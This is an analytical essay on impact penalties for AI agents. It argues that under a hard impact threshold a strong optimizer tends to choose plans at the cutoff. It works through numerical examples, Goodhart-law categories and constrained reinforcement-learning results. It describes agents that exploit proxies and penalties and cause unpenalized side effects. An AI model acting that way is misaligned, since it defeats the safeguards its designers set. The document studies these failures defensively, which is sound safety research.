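# Extremal Goodhart effects at hard impact thresholds

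## Hard impact thresholds and the four kinds of Goodhart failure

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's score when its plans change the world, so that the system changes no more than its task requires. Some versions impose no penalty below a cutoff and, above it, a penalty larger than any score the system could earn from a task. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy, holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. The law is relevant to such a cutoff because a system that searches hard enough usually picks a plan right next to it. Goodhart failures come in several kinds, which have different causes and need different fixes.

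### Side effects and impact measures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains side effects with the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its reward depends only on the box. The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not call for. Designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli) starts from the same difficulty. A reward for making a widget may be easy to write, but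 a penalty for all the harm that widget-making might do is hard to write.

An impact measure replaces the list with a general rule that gives each plan a number, the impact reading, for how much the plan changes the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) splits such a rule into two choices: a baseline, which is the world to compare the outcome with, and a deviation measure, which is the way to compute the distance between the two. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, adds a third choice, the model the agent uses to predict what its plan will do.

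Each choice can go wrong. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If the baseline is the agent doing nothing from now on, a self-driving car entering a bend is compared with a car that crashes. Turner and Multicore's *Impact Regularization* lists two main approaches to measuring deviation. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach other states of the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes it for becoming more or less able to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. The mea­sured impact also depends on how the world is described. Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan is a constant environment under one description and a constantly changing one under another. So a plan's measured impact and its true impact are different quantities, even when they agree.

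### The case for blocking only catastrophes

Ruling out disasters demands less of an impact measure than keeping the agent from breaking any vase. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* takes the less demanding view, describing the purpose of impact penalties as helping to prevent catastrophic actions.

Requiring only low impact is appealing because it seems to need less knowledge of human values. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, 2017) contrasts two ways of making a powerful AI safe. Designers can specify the safety conditions in as much detail as possible, or they can require low impact, so that the AI makes a few more paperclips or kills a few cancer cells and otherwise leaves the world alone. Under the second approach, many goals that would otherwise be dangerous in a powerful system become safe.

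Naiff and Goel gave several reasons to think that impact is easier for designers to learn than values in full. People who disagree about what is good may still agree about what is big. Naiff and Goel's example is that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. Rough indicators are also often enough. The moon's disappearance would count as a large impact even to people who don't value the moon for its own sake, because so much else would change with it. Overestimating impact is fairly harmless too, since it makes the agent somewhat less useful but no more dangerous. These reasons are stronger for large changes than for small ones, so they favour a measure that only has to recognize catastrophes.

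Impact measures still depend partly on human values. Naiff and Goel describe Armstrong's thought experiment in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, shifting the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human is trivial by comparison, so a purely physical measure could misjudge even catastrophes. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed a more everyday example. If an action changes the weather a year later, that probably should not count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into an important city presumably should. Krakovna thought it probably impossible to construct a useful measure that is independent of human values. Yet in the discussion thread *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, she also argued that independence matters little in itself, and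 that the important question is whether designing the measure is easier than teaching an AI human values in general. That seems the right standard, and by that standard the lower bar still has an advantage, though one of degree.

In the same thread Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on decision theory and AI risk, raised a different objection. He suggested that AUP aims only to "avoid catastrophic side effects" because the full range of negative side effects is too complex to capture. Even if AUP achieves this, he argued, nobody could safely use such an AI for ordinary goals, such as inventing a better widget or making someone more successful in life. People would have to reserve it for reducing existential risk, where the stakes justify some lesser harm.

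Part of Wei Dai's objection is an empirical hunch, and there is some evidence against it. Turner and colleagues tested AUP in large, randomly generated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. An agent that preserved its ability to pursue one randomly generated goal completed its task with modest overhead and avoided many side effects, without being told which ones mattered. But these are toy environments, and Wei Dai's doubt was about the real world. The other part of his objection does not depend on the quality of the measure. If a rule blocks only catastrophes, the agent can still choose any plan that falls short of one, including plans that ruin a company or a town. How much that matters depends on which of these plans it picks.

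### The hard threshold and the scaled penalty

Write S(p) for the task score of a plan p, which is what the agent is told to maximize before any penalty, and I(p) for the plan's impact reading. Let c be the cutoff. Under a hard impact threshold the agent maximizes

U(p) = S(p) if I(p) ≤ c, and U(p) = S(p) − K if I(p) > c,

where K is a number larger than anything the agent could gain in task score by crossing the cutoff. If doing nothing has an impact reading of zero, the agent always has at least one plan on the allowed side, and with K this large it never does better on the other. The permitted plans are those with a reading at or below c. Among them the penalty vanishes and U(p) is simply S(p). A boundary plan is a permitted plan whose reading lies at c or just under it.

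Under a scaled penalty the agent maximizes

U(p) = S(p) − λ·I(p),

where λ is a positive number that fixes how much task score one unit of impact costs. The charge starts with the first unit. This is the usual form in the literature, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes the aim in the same way, as a penalty proportional to the size of the impact. That paper also gives a case where size is a bad guide. An AI that runs a chemical process under such a penalty has an incentive to choose the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction yields only harmless waste.

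Designers favor hard thresholds partly because λ is difficult to set. Naiff and Goel explain that if λ is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent may cause high impact that nobody intended. A cautious designer starts with a very high λ and lowers it until the agent does something useful. This assumes that the agent passes smoothly from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", with a range in between where it is both safe and useful, but that range may not exist. A hard threshold doesn't require an exchange rate between impact and task score. Designers estimate the impact at which catastrophe begins and set the cutoff below it, leaving a safety margin.

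A free allowance could also let the agent do more useful work. Rohin Shah wrote in a 2019 newsletter passage, reproduced in the pessimism thread, that an impact measure can hardly be objective, safe and useful all at once, and that researchers had mostly neglected usefulness. Setting the penalty to zero below the cutoff is one way to recover some usefulness. Amodei and colleagues had already mentioned that designers could give the agent a preference for minimal side effects or a limited "budget" of impact. A hard threshold is a budget of this kind.

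In practice, a scaled penalty can also impose a hard cap. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that set out AUP, uses a scaled penalty for an agent whose task score always lies between 0 and 1. Inaction has no penalty and scores at least 0. An action whose scaled penalty is above 1 would leave the agent worse off than inaction even with a perfect task score, so the agent never selects one. In the notation above, this is a hard cap at an impact reading of 1/λ. Under the cap, the scaled penalty still increases with every unit of impact, whereas a hard threshold applies no penalty.

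### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The agent maximizes U, a proxy for what the designers want, which is a finished task with little harm done. They hope that a high U indicates this outcome. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Scott Garrabrant sorted such breakdowns into four kinds in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them formally. In that paper, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse.

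In their basic set-up, a regulator cannot observe the goal G directly, only a metric M. The regulator admits only those states of a system in which M reaches some minimum, and a higher minimum means stronger selection. This minimum applies to something people want more of, whereas the impact cutoff is a maximum on something they want less of. For an AI agent, the counterpart to selection strength is optimization pressure, which is how hard the agent searches, for instance how many plans it compares before choosing the best.

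Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric equals the goal plus a random error, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for lucky errors. For example, if exam scores are the sum of ability and luck, and the two are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a student who scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in ability. Higher scorers are still abler on average, but by less than the difference in their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects, because every inexact metric produces it.

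In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, and more of the proxy can mean less of the goal. Extremal Goodhart has two subtypes.

The first is model insufficiency. People learn a simplified relationship from ordinary cases, where it is nearly right, and selection then moves to cases where the omitted part is large. Suppose the goal equals x − 0.01x² for every x, but someone has only seen values of x between 0 and 1. The straight line "goal equals x" is off by at most 0.01 in that range. At x = 100, the line predicts 100, but the goal is actually 0.

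The second subtype is a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G = M + x up to M = a and G = M + y above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. Even someone who knew exactly how its readings relate to storm damage in moderate wind would be misled if they applied that relationship to a hurricane.

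Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the system, whereas the regressional and extremal kinds require only selection among existing states. For example, a teacher who wants pupils to learn might change their grades in the register. This raises the grades without affecting the learning they used to reflect. Selecting pupils who already have high grades would avoid this mistake, though it would still reward some luck.

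Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. The story goes that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant count adversarial Goodhart as a separate kind because another party causes the failure, although that party may do so through any of the first three kinds.

### A running example

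We can compare these diagnoses with one numerical example. An agent chooses among plans that differ only in their impact i, which can be zero or more. A plan of impact i earns a task score of 2√i and does true harm of 0.05i², in the same units. Raising the impact from 1 to 4 doubles the score, from 2 to 4, and multiplies the harm by sixteen, from 0.05 to 0.8. Catastrophe begins at i = 10, where the harm formula stops applying and the loss exceeds any score the agent could earn. The designers set the cutoff at 9, which leaves a safety margin of 1. For now, each plan's measured impact equals its true impact.

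The proxy is then 2√i for every plan up to 9, and 2√i − K for every plan above. The designers' goal is 2√i − 0.05i² as long as i stays below 10. Among the permitted plans, the two differ by exactly the harm, 0.05i², which the penalty does not count. The example also contains two breaks, one in the world at 10 and one in the penalty at 9. The curves are invented and describe no real system. They are based on the assumptions that each additional unit of impact adds less score and more harm than the one before, and the reliability of any conclusion that uses either assumption depends on whether that assumption is sound.

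If the agent settles on a boundary plan, with an impact of 9 or just under it, the designers have to decide what kind of failure it is. Someone who blames noise in the impact reading will want a lower cutoff. Someone who blames the free allowance below the cutoff may leave the cutoff where it is and change the shape of the penalty. The designers therefore need to know which of the four variants predicts boundary plans, and whether to repair the cutoff, the impact measure, the shape of the penalty, the task, or the optimizer.

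## Why a strong optimizer's plan ends up at the cutoff

Boundary plans follow from the arithmetic of the penalty, even if nobody has measured anything wrongly. Suppose that under a hard impact threshold the best permitted plan scores 6, a plan above the cutoff scores 500, and the penalty K is 1,000. To the agent, the permitted plan is worth 6 and the other one −500. Every plan above the cutoff loses in the same way, and the agent's problem reduces to

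maximize S(p) subject to I(p) ≤ c.

Once K is large enough, doubling it doesn't change the agent's choices, and impact matters to the agent only in whether it exceeds the cutoff.

In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), TurnTrout (Alex Turner, who devised AUP) wrote the same rule as choosing the highest-scoring plan whose impact is at most some allowance R. In the comments, Donald Hobson preferred this constraint to a scaled penalty. He gave the example of a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which a scaled penalty would allow but he did not want any AI to run. A finite K also fails to rule out this plan. TurnTrout replied that utility in his set-up lies between 0 and 1, so any K above 1 is large enough. Designers who cannot bound the task score have to discard every plan above the cutoff before the agent compares scores.

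### The frontier

Let f(i) be the highest task score among all plans with an impact reading of i. The graph of f is the frontier. The agent never chooses a plan below the frontier, because at any given impact it takes the highest-scoring plan. In the running example, plans differ only in their impact, so every plan lies on the frontier and f(i) = 2√i.

Suppose the frontier rises all the way to the cutoff, and the agent is considering a plan with a reading below c. A plan with a slightly higher reading scores more and still carries no penalty, so the agent switches to it. The same reasoning applies to each new plan until the agent reaches c. Even if the last unit of impact adds only a millionth of a point to the task score, the agent takes it, because doing so adds no penalty.

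The score at c must also beat every score at lower impact, which an upward slope at c doesn't guarantee. If the frontier peaked at an impact of 3, dipped, and then climbed toward 9 without reaching its earlier peak, the agent would stop at 3. In TurnTrout's terms, a plan is dominated if another plan has a higher score and no more impact. The agent never chooses a dominated plan. Ties aside, it chooses the undominated plan with the highest impact the cutoff allows.

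How often real frontiers rise is an empirical question, but money, computing power and influence help with most tasks and tend to bring impact with them. An agent with a larger impact allowance can still do everything it could do with a smaller one, so the best permitted score never falls as the cutoff rises. It stays level only if the extra allowance doesn't help.

### The shadow price of impact

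Write V(c) for the best task score the agent can get when the cutoff is c. The shadow price of the constraint is the rate at which this score grows as the cutoff rises:

λ* = dV/dc.

The shadow price λ* is the extra task score that one more unit of allowed impact would make possible. Where the frontier is smooth and rising, λ* equals its slope at the cutoff. If the agent's chosen plan lies below the cutoff, raising the cutoff slightly would not increase the score, so λ* is zero. In both cases, λ*·(c − i*) = 0, where c is the cutoff and i* is the impact of the chosen plan. A positive shadow price therefore means that the plan lies exactly at the cutoff.

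*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard way to turn a limit of this kind back into a single formula. In the notation used here, the agent solves

max over p, min over λ ≥ 0, of S(p) − λ·(I(p) − c).

For a plan above the cutoff, the expression falls without limit as λ grows, so the plan is worthless. For a permitted plan, the expression is smallest at λ = 0, where only the task score remains. Lagrangian methods train an agent by alternately improving it at the current λ and adjusting λ, which they raise if the constrained quantity is above its limit and lower if it is below.

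The shadow price, λ*, also determines how severe a penalty must be to deter the agent from crossing the limit. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) proved for their setting that no strategy can beat the best one within the budget by more than λ* for each unit it goes over. A penalty that starts at the limit and grows by more than λ* per unit beyond it therefore deters crossing as well as a huge K would. If the penalty grows by less than λ* per unit, the agent may still gain by crossing.

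### The running example, solved

With a cutoff of 9 the agent picks i = 9. The plan scores 6 and does true harm of 0.05 × 81 = 4.05, so it is worth 1.95 to the designers. The designers would have preferred the plan that maximizes 2√i − 0.05i². At that plan, one more unit of impact adds as much score as harm:

1/√i = 0.1i, which gives i = 10^(2/3) ≈ 4.64.

Its net value is 3.23. The agent's extra 4.36 units of impact earn 1.69 in task score and cost 2.97 in harm.

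The table covers other cutoffs, and in every row the agent goes to the cutoff. The last two columns give the score and the harm that a small increase in impact would add at that point, per unit of impact.

| Cutoff | Task score | True harm | Net value | Shadow price | Added harm per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 4.64 | 4.31 | 1.08 | 3.23 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
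| 6 | 4.90 | 1.80 | 3.10 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 6.00 | 4.05 | 1.95 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

A cutoff of 4.64 gives the designers exactly the plan they want, and that plan also sits at the cutoff. Settling at the cutoff does damage only if the cutoff is in the wrong place. The cutoff of 9 is so badly placed that a very strict cutoff of 1 would have left the designers just as well off, and anything in between would have been better.

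The designers chose the cutoff of 9 only to prevent catastrophe, so it doesn't account for any lesser harm, as Wei Dai feared. To find the best cutoff, 4.64, they would have to weigh harm against task score, which a hard threshold was meant to let them avoid. They would also have to do this again for each task. For example, if the task score doubled to 4√i, the best cutoff would be 7.37.

### How much search it takes

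So far the agent has found the best permitted plan without fail. A weaker agent compares n permitted plans and takes the one with the highest score. Suppose that the score rises with impact and that the impacts of the plans it comes across are random and uniform between 0 and 9. The plan it takes is then the one with the highest impact of the n. All n impacts fall below some value x with probability (x/9)^n, and from this the expected impact of the winner works out as

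9n/(n + 1).

With a cutoff of 9, the expected impact of the winning plan is 4.5 if the agent draws one random plan, 8 if it picks the best of 8, and 8.9 if it picks the best of 89. The expected distance to the cutoff is 9/(n + 1), so halving it takes roughly twice as many plans. With only 22 plans, there is a 90% chance that the winner lies within the top tenth of the permitted range.

More search soon stops benefiting the designers. The expected task score rises from 4 with one plan to 5.65 with eight and 5.97 with 89, but the expected net value is 2.65 with one plan, 2.41 with eight and 2.01 with 89. With further search, it falls toward 1.95, the net value of the boundary plan.

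Only permitted plans count toward n. If nine out of ten candidates lie above the cutoff, the agent must generate about 890 to compare 89 permitted ones. The result also depends on how score and impact are related. If they were unrelated, the winner's expected impact would stay at 4.5 however long the agent searched.

### When the plan settles somewhere else

In some tasks, the score stops rising at some point. In a version of the running example where the score rises as before up to an impact of 4 and then stays at 4, all plans with impacts between 4 and 9 tie. The plan at 4 is worth 3.2 to the designers, and the plan at 9 is worth slightly less than doing nothing. TurnTrout's version of the constraint breaks ties in favor of lower impact, which selects the plan at 4. But this works only for exact ties, so if the score rose by even a thousandth of a point per unit of impact beyond 4, the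 agent would go to 9 again. Tasks that look finite often leave a gain this small, since an agent that is 99% sure it has delivered a parcel can usually do something to become surer.

Plans may also be scarce near the cutoff. In TurnTrout's example, the available jobs are mowing a lawn for 20 dollars in one hour, tending a garden for 15 dollars in one hour, and a newspaper route for 45 dollars in four hours. Someone who wants the best-paid single job and has a limit of three hours mows the lawn and leaves two hours unused, because no job takes two or three hours. A large space of plans is more likely to thin out toward the cutoff than to run out before it. If the density of plans falls in a straight line to zero at 9, the expected impact of the best of n plans is 3 for one plan, 6.3 for eight and 8.2 for 89, so the best plan still moves toward the cutoff as n grows, but more slowly.

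Weak search has the same effect as a scarcity of plans. An agent that compares only three plans, or stops at the first satisfactory one, may end up anywhere in the permitted range. Scarcity and weak search only delay an agent's arrival at the cutoff, whereas a saturated task keeps even a very strong agent away from it.

### Learners under cost limits

The nearest thing to a test comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers train agents to earn reward while keeping a second quantity, called the cost, below a limit. The cost corresponds to the impact reading and the limit to the cutoff. In most of this work, the limit applies to the average cost over many episodes, whereas a hard impact threshold applies to each plan.

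Pandit and colleagues report the cleanest results. Their algorithm chooses one ready-made controller per episode. In a simulated building, it picks one of eight thermostat schedules each day to save energy while limiting discomfort, measured as degrees outside the range from 21 to 25.5 °C multiplied by hours. The daily discomfort budgets were 2, 20 and 30 degree-hours. In each case, average discomfort first exceeded the budget, while the algorithm was still learning how much discomfort each schedule caused, and then settled at the budget. After 20,000 episodes, all three averages were within 2% of their budgets. A simulated drone that had to limit how far it rose above its target height behaved similarly. Its average overshoot settled at limits of 1, 1.5 and 2 cm within a few thousand episodes. At the tightest limit, 0.5 cm, the average was still up to 0.05 cm away from the limit after 20,000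 episodes.

In these experiments, the shadow price rose as the limits tightened. It went from 0.10 to 0.34 as the building's budget fell from 30 to 2, and from 0.11 to 6.04 between the drone's loosest and tightest limits. A strategy that ignored comfort would cause about 34.9 units of discomfort a day, so a budget above that would have no effect. In another set of runs, Pandit and colleagues capped the weight on discomfort at 0.1. The building's shadow price was 0.31 at a budget of 10, so the capped weight was too low to keep discomfort within the budget, and discomfort stayed near 29 for the whole run.

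The 2% is limited evidence, because whenever the lowest-cost strategy would exceed the budget, the algorithm chooses its weight so that estimated cost equals the budget. Its designers therefore partly built in the settling. The positive shadow prices are better evidence because they are properties of the problem and would be the same for any algorithm. They imply that the best strategy within the budget uses all of it.

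OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and safety costs, gave this kind of work its current form. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed cost limits as the standard way to state safety requirements, partly because a fixed penalty is hard to set in advance. In their tests, Lagrangian methods did better than constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recomputes its penalty at each update.

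Later benchmarks give a mixed picture of where such learners end up. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports final costs as a multiple of the limit. One Lagrangian method, TRPO-Lagrangian, finished at 1.00 on a task in which a robot pushes a box and at 1.01 on a running task with a speed limit. Another, PPO-Lagrangian, finished at 0.00 on the same running task and earned almost the same reward, so using the allowance seems to have added very little reward there. That makes sense if the cost was counted as it usually is for these running tasks, as the number of time steps spent above a speed threshold, with an allowance of 25 steps in an episode of 1,000. Speeding for so few steps can hardly add much distance, so the learner has little reason to use up its allowance.

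In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, PPO-Lagrangian kept close to the limit at several settings, and tighter limits led to lower reward. Both results fit a rising frontier. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares algorithms on two simple tasks with a cost limit of 0.5. CPO slowly converged to the best strategy, roughly within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge. *CRAX* (2026), another benchmark, gives the win to the algorithm with the highest reward among those whose cost stays below 25. This rule is a hard threshold, so an algorithm that gives up reward to reduce its cost from 24 to 5 can only hurt its chance of winning.

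The strongest contrary evidence comes from Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They used five standard methods to train a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 25 on average cost per episode. The three methods with the highest returns, each with a return above 25, had average costs of 47 to 52, about twice the limit. CPO's average cost was 19, under the limit, but its return was only 2.9, so it had hardly learned the task. The derivation describes the best permitted plan, and a learner that fails to find that plan can end up well above or below the limit. Tetteh and Fleming also note that Lagrangian training guarantees nothing about the limit when neural networks are involved.

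The results also show that a strategy can meet a limit on average cost while far exceeding that limit in some episodes. For example, a strategy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of another 10 has an average cost of 10, which is within a limit of 25. In the navigation experiments, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. A learner whose average cost is at the limit may therefore exceed it often, which an agent under a hard impact threshold would not do. So the experiments support the general point about constrained optima better than they support any forecast about individual plans.

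Language models provide an example of a penalty that is flat up to the limit. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, trained small models to solve mathematics problems within a budget of tokens, the word fragments that such models produce. They first considered a penalty that rises with every token, but it pushed the models toward extremely short answers. They then penalized only tokens beyond the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the trained model's answers averaged 1,556, 1,869, 2,448 and 3,976 tokens on four benchmarks, the last of which was the hardest. The averages before training were between 3,019 and 8,140. The budget applied to the average over the training problems, so an exact match on each benchmark isn't expected. Still, the answers ended up in the neighborhood of the budget, and the penalty no longer pushed the model to shorten them once the training average was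 within it.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, studied agents that complete office-style errands by writing code over many turns. They told the agents the budget, which limited turns, tokens or calls to other programs, and compared reward schemes that penalized overspending in different ways. Success generally rose with spending, so the frontier sloped upward. Under limits on turns or tokens, the trained agents generally spent more when they had a larger budget. They also economized when turns were scarce, as expected with a positive shadow price. Under three of the reward schemes, agents made about 1.9 calls per turn when they had 10 turns, against 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Limits on calls had much less effect. Under those limits, the difficulty of the errand largely determined how many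 calls the agents made, much as in a task that saturates.

The reward scheme closest to a hard threshold gave −1 for any overspending, even if the agent had completed the errand, so failing within the budget was always better than succeeding outside it. Agents trained this way generally kept to their budgets best, but they fell an average of 6.0 percentage points short of the best within-budget success rate, compared with 3.3 points for agents that received zero reward for overspending. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit. An agent that cannot predict exactly how much of its budget the next step will use has good reason to stop early when the penalty for crossing the limit is severe, and it would stop closer to the limit as its predictions improved.

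## Extremal Goodhart: a penalty that is flat below the cutoff

A hard impact threshold gives every permitted plan the same penalty, even though some do much more harm than others. In the running example, a plan with an impact of 1 does 0.05 of harm and a plan with an impact of 9 does 4.05. This difference has no effect on the agent's choice, which is the main reason to classify boundary plans as cases of extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes a system into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal.

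### Side effects and flat proxies

The same reasoning makes side effects in general an extremal problem. The box-moving robot's reward is flat with respect to the vase, meaning it doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks. The designers' favorite plan, which moves the box and spares the vase, maximizes the reward, but so does every plan that moves the box equally well and breaks the vase, a socket or a wall. Most of the plans that tie for the highest reward are bad, and the robot has no reason to prefer a good one. This is model insufficiency, with the reward as the simplified model of what the designers want.

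The saturated version of the running example, in which all plans with impacts between 4 and 9 tie, has this structure. If the score instead keeps rising with impact, the tie disappears, and the designers' preferred plan, at an impact of 4.64, scores lower than every permitted plan with a higher impact. The flat penalty makes the agent indifferent to harm below the cutoff, and the rising task score gives it a reason to choose plans that do more harm.

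Impact measures are one proposed remedy for flat proxies because they add a term for what the task reward leaves out. But an impact measure with a hard threshold c still leaves the proxy flat everywhere below c.

The boundary between extremal and regressional effects is less clear. One way to draw it is to compare the objective the designers wrote with the best one they could have written in the same form. The gap between those two counts as extremal, and any gap remaining between the best one and the designers' goal counts as regressional. For a single task, a hard threshold can be perfect, since a cutoff of 4.64 leads to exactly the plan the designers want. But suppose one cutoff has to serve two equally common tasks, with scores of 2√i and 4√i. The best shared cutoff is 6.08, which loses 0.15 on the first task and 0.13 on the second compared with a separate ideal cutoff for each. A cutoff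 of 9 loses 1.28 and 0.19. About four-fifths of the loss at 9 therefore comes from where the designers put the cutoff, and would count as extremal. The line isn't firm, because a badly chosen form can also go systematically wrong at high impact, which looks like an extremal effect too.

### From ordinary plans to boundary plans

In the simplified model here, permitted plans do no harm. The harm this leaves out equals 2.5% of the task score at an impact of 1, 20% at 4, and 67.5% at 9. Manheim and Garrabrant note that people may end up with such a model because they have too few observations or preferred a simpler measure. Designers who use a hard threshold usually do so for simplicity, knowing that harm below the cutoff isn't zero.

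How long the simplification goes unnoticed depends on the plans the agent comes across. The earlier calculation assumed that all impacts between 0 and 9 were equally common. The table instead assumes that impacts average about 1 and that higher ones become exponentially rarer up to the cutoff. It uses the impact that one plan in n exceeds as the typical impact of the winner among n plans.

| Plans compared | Impact of the winner | Task score | Net value |
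|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 3.03 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 4.59 | 4.29 | 3.23 |
| 1,000 | 6.79 | 5.21 | 2.91 |
| 10,000 | 8.41 | 5.80 | 2.27 |
| 100,000 | 8.92 | 5.97 | 1.99 |

Designers who test the agent with 10 plans and then with 100 see the task score and the net value rise together. At 100 plans, the agent happens to settle almost exactly where they want it to. At 100,000 plans the result is worse than at 10, though nothing in the two smaller tests suggests that a stronger search will make things worse.

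*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes extremal Goodhart as frightening because the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization and then fail when optimization becomes strong enough. The paper compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, because regressional Goodhart causes trouble within the range of familiar cases and extremal Goodhart causes it outside that range.

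By this standard, the extremal diagnosis depends on the assumption that high-impact plans are rare. If all permitted impacts are equally common, the expected net value rises from 2.65 with one plan to 2.78 with two, then falls to 2.71 with three. Designers would notice the decline in their earliest tests, and they would be familiar with plans near the cutoff. But the assumption that high-impact plans are rare seems more realistic for a cutoff placed just short of catastrophe, because few everyday plans come close to causing one.

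### Where the harm jumps

So far the harm has grown smoothly, but at an impact of 10 it jumps. This is a regime change, the other subtype of extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two sources of such a change. An instrument may become biased in some region, like the wind gauge that reads too low in a storm, or the process itself may work differently there. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than it does above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A catastrophe is a change of the second kind, because the world behaves differently past 10 even if every impact reading is correct.

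With the cutoff at 9 and catastrophe beginning at 10, no permitted plan crosses into the other regime, so model insufficiency explains the whole loss of 1.28 in the running example. The change in regime still matters because the agent settles so close to it. Suppose the designers are wrong and catastrophe really begins at 8.5. If all permitted impacts are equally common, the chance of catastrophe rises with the strength of the agent, from 6% for a randomly chosen permitted plan to 72% for the best of 22 plans and 99% for the best of 89.

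Evidence from low-impact plans is much more useful for predicting the smooth harm than for locating the jump. Designers who measure harm of 0.05 at an impact of 1 and 0.8 at an impact of 4 can guess that harm grows with the square of impact, and would correctly predict 4.05 at 9. They could not locate the jump from any measurements below it. They could estimate how much they lose by using a flat penalty from experience with safe plans, but to place the cutoff safely they need some other knowledge of how catastrophes begin.

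### When the edge decides

A geometric example shows how an edge can come to matter more than a correlation. A proxy M and a goal G each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Without any limits, the average G among points with a given M is 0.8M. This falls short of M, which is the regressional effect, but G still rises with M on average, so searching for the highest M makes sense.

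Now suppose that only points inside the circle M² + G² ≤ 9 are possible. This removes fewer than 3% of the points, so someone who looked at a modest sample would hardly notice. The agent compares a number of points and takes the one with the highest M.

| Points compared (about) | M of the winner | Average G at that M | Average G without the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 130 | 2.1 | 1.45 | 1.68 |
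| 1,800 | 2.5 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 17,000 | 2.7 | 1.04 | 2.16 |
| 1,100,000 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 2.32 |

At M = 2.5, the correlation predicts an average G of 2.00, but no point inside the circle with that M has a G above 1.66. The maximum possible G falls as M approaches 3, where the only possible point has G = 0. With more than a few hundred points to choose from, the winning point depends on the shape of the possible region and hardly on the correlation.

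A hard threshold resembles this example if the task score is M, the net value to the designers is G, and the cutoff is the edge. A strong search goes to the edge, and the edge's position determines what the designers get. But the circle causes the loss, since without it the agent would find points with ever higher G, whereas removing the cutoff from the running example would let the agent go past 10 and into catastrophe. The geometric example therefore supports the claim that strong selection ends at an edge, but it gives no reason to think that the cutoff itself does harm.

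A positive correlation between a proxy and a target doesn't establish that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). In the running example, the correlation between task score and net value is 0.53 if all permitted impacts are equally common, yet the plan with the highest task score is worth less to the designers than an average plan.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a text generator that has three possible outputs. Two are common, each with a probability of 0.49, and have acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4. Their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare output has the highest reward even though it is the least acceptable. In ordinary use, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 and the average acceptability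 is 0.74, but a system that always picks the output with the highest reward gets an acceptability of only 0.4.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about what happens to attributes that a proxy omits. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

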